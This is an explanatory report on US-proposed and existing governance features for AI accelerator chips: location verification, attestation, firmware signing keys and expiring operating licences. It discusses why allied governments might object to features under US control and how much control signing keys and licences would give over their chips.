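# Allied objections to US-controlled governance features in AI chips

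## What the United States has proposed and required, and why allies are affected

An accelerator is a chip that does the heavy computation of training and running AI models. The best-known ones come from the US company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which accelerators may go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers these limits through export licences. The limits don't fully work, because smugglers move chips on to China from the countries where they first arrive, and Chinese companies rent computing time in third countries without importing any chips.

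American lawmakers and officials have begun to consider using chips themselves to help enforce export controls. A chip governance feature is any hardware, firmware or software on an accelerator that lets an outside party check or limit where or how someone uses the chip. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a chip, and the chip normally rejects it unless it carries the maker's signature.) China is the target, but the same products also go to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe, where the features would work equally well. Few allied governments have spoken publicly about such features. Only a few objections are on record, and most of those that allies might raise are inferred from related disputes, such as those over export licensing or cloud services.

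### Locating, reporting and restricting

Location verification is a feature that lets an outsider check whether an exported chip is at the location given by its seller or export licence. In the ping-based version, a landmark server (a machine at a known location) sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of one millisecond means that at most 100 kilometres of cable separate them.

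Other features report on use. Telemetry is operating data, such as power draw, activity and health, that a machine sends to a remote service. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip that proves its identity and the firmware it is running. Workload verification would also check what kind of computation the chip is doing.

Allies worry most about features that would restrict or stop a chip. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. Geofencing ties a chip's operation to a place. Disablement authority, commonly called a kill switch, is the legal and technical power to stop or degrade a chip already in a customer's hands. People often wrongly call this a "backdoor". A backdoor is an undisclosed means of accessing or controlling a device, which could include an undisclosed location check but not a kill switch that the maker announces.

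US policy has made considerable progress towards locating chips, some towards identifying who uses them and, in published law, hardly any towards switching them off.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. Members of the House introduced it as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate companion the same month. Both bills set a 180-day deadline for location checks. The House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, works in stages.

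Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require location verification on every covered product before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it inside a foreign country. Covered products are advanced chips, and computers containing them, that fall within a few export-control categories. By the same deadline, the Secretary must also require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they get credible information that a product is not at the location on the application, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with. Where a licence names a site, this reporting duty would cover a move from Munich to Warsaw as well as a shipment to Shenzhen.

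Within a year the Secretary must also assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including workload verification and methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include restricting them remotely. If the Secretary finds any mechanism appropriate, the bill makes it compulsory within two more years. The assessment may serve smuggling enforcement, but also "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States" that the Secretary thinks fit. That wording would concern an allied lawyer because it does not limit later features to the problem of China.

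The bill has no exemption for allies. It applies to any "foreign country".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main clauses. Rehman is a lay critic who wants the bill stricter and faster, and the quotations are more useful than the commentary.

| | House bill as introduced, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
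|---|---|---|
| First requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What it must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
| Means | Location verification on the product | Several options, including ping-based checks and periodic on-site audits |
| Trigger for a report to BIS | Credible information of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Failure of the mechanism to confirm that no diversion has happened, after reasonable time for repair |
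| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years |
| Imposing them | The Secretary "shall" | The Secretary "may" |
| Register of chips and their users | The Secretary may keep one | The Secretary may keep one |

The change in what the mechanism must establish probably helps allies more than the extra time does, because showing that a chip is not in China takes much less information than showing which building in Osaka it is in. The new reporting trigger is worse for them. The introduced text required evidence that a chip had strayed, whereas the committee's wording triggers a report to BIS when a chip cannot confirm its status for long enough, even if the cause is a cautious network administrator.

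Supporters and opponents disagree most about kill switches. A supporters' factsheet, *The Chip Security Act*, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could still build such a mechanism, and Commerce would keep any power it may hold under other statutes. Whether the clause would stop the Secretary from choosing a restrictive mechanism at the later stage is arguable, because a court could read "requiring" as covering regulations under the Act or only the Act's own words. The introduced House bill had no such clause. The amendments very probably added it, since the factsheet quotes the audit option in the same words as the committee text.

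The clause is still a real concession, because someone who knew only the 2025 text could reasonably fear that Congress was ordering a study of remote disablement and requiring action on its findings. But the quoted words do not prohibit disablement, so they would not satisfy an allied government that wanted a guarantee against it.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three China-focused export-control measures to that bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compare the versions of the bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed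 by mid-October. The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation when Rehman wrote on 18 November, with a final text due in December.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes a Politico report, calls this his first such signal and a significant endorsement. A few days later Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass the defence bill's export-control provisions without delay. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Banks said that measures from several senators, including Cotton, were "baked into that bill". Cotton sponsors the Senate's Chip Security Act, so the defence bill probably includes some form of it, but Banks's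 remark does not show which form.

Scott's endorsement came on the day his Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on export controls, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the only witness, and much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of passing chips to China. Huang conceded to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

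In his opening statement, Scott asked whether American companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" and declared that technology "built for Americans must advance our American cause" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was talking about China and Nvidia's loyalty, but a government in Seoul or Paris that runs its hospitals or defence research on American accelerators might still wonder what happens when its own cause conflicts with the American one.

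### What is already in force or on its way

On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing and before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's tool for monitoring large numbers of chips, and Nvidia says it lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". The company introduced it in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

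Nvidia's requirement applies to non-US neoclouds, with no distinction between Malaysia and Finland, but not to American ones. Nvidia does not mention companies, universities or ministries abroad that own accelerators for their own use, so for now they appear not to be covered. It is unclear whether an American neocloud's data centre in Europe counts as "non-US".

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and open source, and that Nvidia had earlier pitched it as a convenient way to see a whole fleet on one screen, monitor its health and verify its integrity cryptographically. Nvidia now makes using the tool a condition of business for one class of customer. Bloomberg's reporters, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, described the whole package as a shift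 from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

This policy is Nvidia's own, and no statute requires it. That makes it easier to accept in one respect, since Nvidia can relax it for a good customer. But it is also worse, because the Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause would not bind Nvidia's commercial terms, and foreign governments have no comment period in which to object to them.

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires no feature on any chip, but it makes data centres worldwide answerable to BIS for who their customers are.

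The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for accelerators going to data centres, "wherever located", that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, chiefly China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as one. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Nvidia H100, a mainstream accelerator of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so a cluster of about 750, modest by current standards, reaches the threshold.

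The duty also applies after the chip is sold. A Dutch data centre that bought accelerators without planning to serve Chinese customers would need a US licence for the change of use if it later signed up a large one. The duty still applies if the chip is built into a European-made server, because the rule removes the usual exemption for small amounts of American content. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

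A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers prone to diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU's large economies are not on the list, though the Commerce Secretary can add countries to it. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system.

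The timing alone would irritate a partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November and it became binding four days later, while public comments stay open until 19 January 2027. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rules for a data centre in Osaka can therefore change within a week, on the initiative of White House security staff.

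Allies are on record objecting to one related US policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. BIS dropped the plan in May 2025 "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster, and the new rule formally repeals it. Those protests concerned licensing and countries' tier rankings, not features in the chips. They still show that allies will object to US chip controls aimed at other countries, and that Washington sometimes withdraws them.

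### The case for verification, and the industry's case against

Supporters first point to the scale of smuggling. Their factsheet estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. If that is right, smugglers moved more chips that year than the roughly 100,000 that Fleet Intelligence covers today.

Supporters also argue that checking location is cheap and unintrusive. A ping-based check places a chip within about 50 miles, needs only a software update, and cannot read the customer's data or slow the chip down. Prototypes run on H100s. Supporters have the stronger case on feasibility. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

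Their assurance about government access is less convincing. According to the factsheet, location data stays with companies unless there is a problem to report, and the Act permits no government surveillance. But the bill as introduced lets the Secretary of Commerce verify the ownership and location of any exported chip and keep a record of each chip's location and user. Rehman finds the same optional register in the committee's text. Commerce may never use this power, but if it did, the register would include chips belonging to allied ministries.

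The supporters' argument with most appeal for allies is that location verification would let them buy more chips. Without it, supporters say, Washington must either block sales to whole regions, which pushes customers towards Chinese suppliers and makes the United States look unreliable, or sell widely and accept smuggling. If chips could prove where they are, trusted partners could have more of them with less paperwork. The bill as introduced anticipates "streamlined and larger shipments" for more international partners, and calls for yearly recommendations from the Secretary on loosening controls for countries whose chips carry approved mechanisms.

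Some customers would accept that bargain. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales for International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new rules risk "vilifying an entire region" and put honest customers through another layer of compliance. But he said the company will install Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helps get approvals.

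The bargain has two weaknesses. First, the introduced bill does not require Commerce to loosen any controls. It mentions larger shipments only in a statement of Congress's opinion, and its yearly recommendations are not binding. The November rule is also discouraging, because its exemption for the five listed countries applies to companies with American parents, whether or not their chips can verify their location. Second, some allies would gain little. Malaysia needs a licence and could benefit from a faster one, but Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany need none for ordinary purchases. Verification would mainly protect them against future restrictions, while creating a new dependence now. That is little benefit unless they believe Washington would otherwise tighten the rules on them too.

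American industry opposes the bill for its own reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for chipmakers, is among the opponents, and Rehman assumes, without giving evidence, that its pressure produced the longer deadlines. A factsheet from the bill's supporters, which is specific but not neutral, summarises a joint letter from technology and semiconductor trade associations. The associations call the technology untested, want it "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, and point out that many data centres are "air-gapped", with no outside connection over which to answer a ping. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade body, warns that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Nvidia's slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

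Supporters reply, fairly, that a demand for proof at scale before deployment can never be met. For air-gapped sites, they point to the bill's other routes to compliance, which are on-site audits and "certifications by a U.S.-headquartered entity, or its subsidiaries" with secure control of the chips. Certification would work for an American cloud company with an air-gapped data centre in Germany, but a German competitor cannot certify itself and would have to admit auditors or connect its site to a network. Industry's warning about competitiveness concerns American sellers, but this clause could give American cloud companies an advantage over allied ones. European governments already sensitive about digital sovereignty (a state's ability to run its digital systems without another state being able to cut them off or read them) are likely to notice.

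Nvidia's position has changed since the slogan. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool to detect and prevent smuggling. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the work needs government as a partner. Allies that relied on Nvidia's commercial interest to keep the US government out of their data centres can rely on it less than they could a year ago.

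### The allied firms behind an American chip

Companies in allied countries also help make the chips. Nvidia designs its accelerators, but TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the most advanced ones. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Zeiss in Germany supplies their optics. Tokyo Electron in Japan makes equipment that the same factories need.

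The November rule also applies to these firms. Chip factories and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced logic chips were controlled data-centre products, and BIS has now left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is based in a country that needs a licence. TSMC and Samsung must therefore investigate their customers for the US government. If a later law requires new security hardware in the chips, TSMC would have to manufacture it.

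## How signing keys and licences give control over a chip

Control over an accelerator in use comes from a few secret signing keys, and Nvidia holds nearly all of them. Manufacturing the accelerator, as TSMC does for Nvidia, gives a company little control. A Dutch or Japanese company can therefore supply an essential part of an accelerator, or own 10,000 of them, and have no say over what firmware the accelerators accept.

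Nvidia publishes only part of its chips' security design. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used experiments, patents, talks and forum posts to piece together the H100's security system. Newer chips may differ in the details.

### From the factory to the data centre

A signing key is a secret number that produces digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret can make one. The chip needs a public key, or a fingerprint of one, stored where its owner can't alter it. Nvidia has not said where all of these are stored in the H100. Gu and colleagues suspect that the key for one security processor's firmware is in the hardware itself or in write-once memory.

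When an H100 powers on, several small processors inside it start in sequence, and each apparently checks Nvidia's signature on the next one's firmware before running it. On some boards, a security chip from Microchip, another American company, helps check the first firmware in the sequence. Because of these checks, a French ministry that owns H100s cannot run its own firmware on them or pay a French company to remove a function it dislikes.

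This kind of lock is normal and often helps the owner, because it also keeps out thieves and malware. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites the security module in Apple's phones and laptops as a good example. The difficulty for an ally is that a foreign company holds the only key.

With the signing key, Nvidia can release firmware that adds new functions, such as slowing the chip under certain conditions. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021. Some of the H100's firmware comes with the ordinary driver, so a routine update could carry such a change.

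Somebody at the data centre still has to install the update. The owner can refuse, but would then miss later security fixes. Installing it may be irreversible, because the H100 has rollback protection. The chip keeps a counter that only goes up, and rejects any firmware older than the count. This is meant to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, but it would work equally well to stop an owner from reinstalling the last version without a restriction.

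Checking an update before installing it is hard because much of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine how one of the security processors gets its firmware updates. They also scanned about four million locations in the H100's control registers with its confidential mode switched on. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned values whose purpose Nvidia has not publicly explained. An allied security agency would therefore have to trust much that it could not verify, although the unexplained values are not evidence of a backdoor.

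Nvidia also burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, and according to its patents, only one processor inside the chip can read that key. The chip uses it to certify a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports. Each report contains 64 records, mostly fingerprints of firmware and settings. The customer's checking software, called a verifier, compares these records with reference values from Nvidia.

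The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to confirm that an attestation report came from a real Nvidia chip. The certificates cover the attestation key, the individual chip, the authority that provisioned it, the chip model and, at the top, Nvidia's root. Nvidia describes a similar chain for the security chip in one of its network switches. An internal service manages the root, the next key down is at headquarters, and each manufacturing facility has its own signing authority. Customers can't substitute a Japanese or European authority. For a related group of security controllers, Nvidia says it does not support certificates from anyone else.

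Certificates can also be revoked. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports in real time whether a device certificate is still valid, and the verifier uses it to check each certificate in the chain. The usual reason to revoke one would be a stolen key or a serious flaw.

Revocation makes the chip fail attestation but doesn't switch it off. Nvidia calls attestation the "gatekeeper" to confidential computing, the mode that hides a customer's data from the data centre's operator. A hospital that processes patient records on rented machines might depend on that mode, but a weather service running forecasts on its own machines might never notice the revocation.

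An ally could see a revocation and partly work around it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists results that include a certificate's status and the reason for any revocation. The customer runs the verifier, so an allied government could write one that ignores a revocation it considers political. It could also keep copies of the firmware reference values, which anyone can download from a public service, according to the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. But it could not make a foreign customer or an American auditor accept the result. Running the check locally doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel's local verifier for Nvidia chips, for example, still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

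### Licences that run out

Nothing in this chain lets Nvidia stop a chip whose owner installs no updates and ignores Nvidia's servers. An operating licence would.

Two American research organisations, CNAS and RAND, proposed the idea in 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and a current licence where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as software companies renew product keys. Early versions could reach exported chips as firmware updates, starting with countries where the risk of smuggling is high.

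CNAS presented governance features in chips as a way to make export controls narrower, and it urged Washington to coordinate with allies, naming Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. It also wrote that once the features were in the chips, they "need not be used immediately". That is sensible preparation for US planners, but it means a South Korean buyer would own hardware with a dormant restriction that somebody else can activate.

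Under RAND's slightly less restrictive version, which it called offline licensing, a chip with an expired licence would fall back to 1% of its performance, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

Petrie then worked out a minimal design that needs only firmware. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

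In this design, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, and Nvidia's signature protects the firmware. Nvidia could therefore replace the regulator's key by signing a new version of the firmware. An ally that received its own licensing key would still depend on whoever signs the firmware.

Suppose that a company in South Korea runs 10,000 accelerators on 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates. About 333 licences run out each day, and the issuer normally replaces them. If the renewals stop, the number of chips still running after *t* days is 10,000 × (1 − *t*/30):

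- after 10 days, about 6,667
- after 20 days, about 3,333
- after 30 days, none.

Useful capacity could fall faster than that. Accelerators often sit eight to a server, and a large job may need all eight. If the expiry dates are random within each server, the chance that all eight chips still have a licence after 10 days is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so only about 49 of the company's 1,250 servers would be fully working. Giving all the chips in a server the same expiry date would raise that to about 833. Under RAND's version, the chips would slow down instead of stopping, so after 30 days the whole fleet would do the work of 100 chips.

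Spare licences would delay the shutdown. If the company had stored one unused licence for every chip, all its chips would keep working for the first 30 days, and the last would stop on day 60. An ally might want such a stockpile, like an oil reserve, in case its supply is cut off. But Petrie lists stockpiling as an attack on the system, and suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used up its old licences before they issue more.

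Licences that expire allow a chip to be stopped remotely without sending it a command, which the owner could block because the owner controls the network. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. Even an air-gapped data centre would need new licences when the old ones expired, though in Petrie's scheme it could apply for them by email.

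The issuer can disable the chips by withholding new licences, without sending a hostile signal or announcing a decision. For the first few days, a refusal looks the same as a delay. The issuer could blame a backlog, a compliance review or a broken server while the Korean company lost the use of 3% of its original fleet each day. A real backlog could have the same effect by accident.

Later proposals kept the idea and in some ways extended it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would make chips periodically confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them, and deactivate or limit themselves in unauthorised places. It acknowledges that this would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using licences to help countries trust one another's compliance with safety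 rules, but lists resistance to tampering by states as an unsolved problem.

The 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, would put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules. That processor could require new firmware about every three months and block the chip without it. The updates would in effect be an operating licence, because whoever signs them could stop the chips by withholding them.

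Petrie and colleagues suggest guarding against abuse with a "baseline ruleset", a set of computations that a chip would always allow, with or without a licence. It might cover small clusters, or approved AI models with particular safeguards. A hospital could then keep its diagnostic model running through a dispute with Washington, although a national laboratory could not train a new large model. However, the designers could not reliably fix a loophole in the baseline later, because an owner who liked the loophole would refuse the update. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that several governments sign licences together, which would help only if no single firmware signer could undo the arrangement.

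### What exists and what is still an idea

No allied government is known to have publicly objected to signing keys or operating licences as such. One reason may be that the licences don't exist yet. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative.

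Signed firmware and attestation are already in commercial use on the H100. Ansari rates a licensing system built on these features as near-term, but rates one that could withstand a hostile state as requiring research, meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Hardware off-switches and chip-enforced licences are in the same category. One such design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt the part it guards. Ansari doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against electrical attacks. Joint cryptographic control of training runs by several parties is rated speculative.

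The research rating is less reassuring for allies than it looks, because a licence system could be good enough to control them well before it could control the smugglers it was meant for. Much of the missing work concerns owners who attack their own chips with lasers, probes or voltage glitches. A smuggler may try that, but a German hospital or a Japanese bank almost certainly won't. The firmware-only version might be enough for law-abiding owners like these, and Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six.

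CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security, and older chips without it would stay in use for years after that. Allies still have time to influence the design, though less than they had in 2024.

Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring research technically but speculative politically, because giving one country the authority to disable chips creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable". This is a scholar's forecast rather than a statement from any of those states, but it is reasonable given how little an owner could do in the 30-day example.

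### From Nvidia's power to Washington's

Nvidia controls its signing keys and has strong commercial reasons not to misuse them, since foreign customers would stop buying its chips. Allies have more to worry about if the US government can direct how Nvidia uses the keys, which export law already partly allows.

American export rules cover items of US origin anywhere in the world, as well as foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software. They therefore apply to an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan. *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, an anonymous guide from Compute Law Blog, gives the same interpretation. A chip in Osaka remains subject to these rules after the sale, and sending it to Seoul counts as a re-export.

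An export licence is the legal permission for a shipment, not the file that a chip checks. Under BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, officials may revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "in whole or in part, without notice", even if nobody has broken a rule. According to a 2011 notice, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, they may also act when the United States later acquires an interest in stopping the transaction, including a foreign-policy interest. Officials can also revoke the exceptions that let some exports go ahead without a licence, under eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*.

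Export licences can also carry conditions. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes a January 2026 condition that limits a chip model's exports to China to half of its sales for use in the United States. Washington could make a technical feature a condition in the same way. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tying export permission to security features such as offline licensing. Washington could also press owners of chips already abroad to install licensing firmware without ordering them to. Petrie suggests that owners who decline it could lose their favourable treatment for future purchases, or their warranty.

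When an ally can buy chips without an export licence, the US government has no licence to revoke. But it can impose a licence requirement without issuing a public rule. BIS can write to a single company and tell it that a particular product now needs a licence for a particular destination. Nvidia received such an order in August 2022 covering its top AI chips for China, an episode CNAS cites for the revenue it cost the industry. BIS could use the same procedure for an ally, though that would be extraordinary.

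BIS can also issue a temporary denial order against a company that it believes is about to break the rules. The standard terms forbid others to service American-controlled equipment that the company holds. Such an order could cut a foreign data centre off from Nvidia's support within days.

These are mainly powers to forbid. BIS can tell Nvidia not to ship chips and, in some cases, not to service them. None of these provisions clearly lets it order Nvidia to sign hostile firmware and send it to Munich. A president might claim emergency powers to do that, and Nvidia might fight the order in court. This limit gives allies a lot of protection for chips now in use, because those chips still work without their maker's support.

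Operating licences would remove most of that protection. If the law treated a licence renewal as an export or a service, BIS would only have to forbid renewals. Nvidia could comply without taking any action, and the chips would stop working as their licences expired. Whether BIS could treat renewals this way under its present rules is untested, because no renewals exist yet. But an agency drafting a licensing scheme would almost certainly settle the question.

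A foreign chip owner could probably expect little help from American judges. Cremean (2026), a law-review article on the 2018 export-control statute, concludes that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. US policy has also been moving towards control after export. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes Washington as trying to shape outcomes "beyond the point of shipment", and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the abandoned 2025 rule as keeping exported computing power "tethered to U.S. regulatory oversight". Neither paper is about operating licences, but an ally's lawyer would still want the limits of any future licence scheme set in a treaty or statute, because the current administration's promises would not bind the next one.

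The table lists each secret and what an ally could do about its use. The first three rows describe chips on sale now, and the last describes a proposal.

| Secret | Holder | Power it gives | Could an ally detect its use? | Could an ally block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | Decides which firmware runs, and can add or remove restrictions | Partly: a new version is visible, but its full behaviour is not | Yes, by refusing the update and going without later fixes |
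| Device identity key | The chip itself, in its fuses | Proves which chip is answering; a thief with a copy could impersonate it | The owner can see ordinary requests, but probably not a copied key | The owner can refuse to answer, and then fails attestation |
| Certificate keys | Nvidia's headquarters and its signing authorities at factories | Vouch for a chip, or withdraw that support | Yes: the verifier shows the status and the reason | Only for its own purposes; outsiders can still reject the chip |
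| Operating-licence key | Nobody yet; proposals name the maker, a regulator or several governments | Keeps a chip running, or lets it stop | Yes, when a renewal fails to arrive, though the reason may be unclear | No, once any stored licences run out |

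## What location checks and telemetry reveal, and to whom

Unlike operating licences, location checks and telemetry already work. No allied government seems to have publicly objected to either, so allies' likely objections have to be inferred from older disputes over American surveillance. Their strength depends on what the data reveals and who can obtain it.

### How far away a chip can be

In a ping-based check, the landmark server measures the time, *T*, between sending its message and receiving the chip's signed reply. The chip takes at least a known time, *p*, to process the message, so the signal travels for at most *T* − *p*.

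If the chip is at distance *d*, the signal covers 2*d* on its way there and back. At a speed *v*, that takes at least 2*d*/*v*. So 2*d*/*v* ≤ *T* − *p*, which rearranges to:

*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*)/2

Suppose a server in Frankfurt sends a request to a chip and gets a signed reply 8 milliseconds later. If the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign, the signals spent at most 6 milliseconds travelling there and back. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.006 / 2 = 600 kilometres away.

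A circle with a 600-kilometre radius around Frankfurt includes Paris, Berlin, Prague and Milan, but comes nowhere near China. That distance is only a maximum, and the chip is probably much closer, because cables take detours and routers add delays. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that officials can use the delay to "rule out that the chip is further away".

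The maximum radius also depends on the values assumed for *p* and the signal's speed. Overestimating *p* by one millisecond would wrongly cut 100 kilometres from the radius. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, in case part of the route is faster than ordinary fibre. The same 6 milliseconds would then give a radius of 900 kilometres.

The check is less useful close to China. A 600-kilometre circle around Seoul includes the Chinese port of Dalian, about 500 kilometres away. Fuzhou is about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a server in Taipei could rule it out only if the travel time were below 2.5 milliseconds. South Korea and Taiwan might therefore have to accept more precise checks than Germany to prove that a chip is not in China.

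Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. *The Chip Security Act*, a second paper by supporters, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more servers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even an accuracy of 20 miles isn't enough to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

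Satellite positioning would be more precise than ping-based checks, but its signals are easier to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls. An owner can also fool ping-based checks by slowing the replies, which makes a chip look farther away. Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the area where the chip could be would then probably look suspiciously large.

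### What the server's operator learns

The operator learns from one ping which chip answered, when, from what network address, and roughly where it was. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Mulligan that this "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

A long record of pings reveals more than a single ping, though Burga is right about the single ping. If 5,000 chips respond from a Dutch company's network in March and 8,000 in June, the operator knows how fast the company is growing. Under the bill's strictest option, a chip would have to signal its location whenever it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The record would then show when new machines started up and old ones restarted, too.

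Location pings can't show who is using a chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. This limit protects customers' privacy, but a regulator worried about remote rental most wants to know who the user is, so a government that began with location checks would have a reason to ask for usage data later.

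It is also hard to tell why a chip hasn't responded to a location check. CSIS notes that large cloud companies, for example, rarely run all their chips at once. A spare chip in a Rotterdam storeroom could fail to respond just as one smuggled to Shenzhen could. Under the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, the Rotterdam chip's owner could still be reported to BIS.

### What the checks achieve and cost

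CSET published its assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of locating a chip, including inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software and geolocation. They looked for methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

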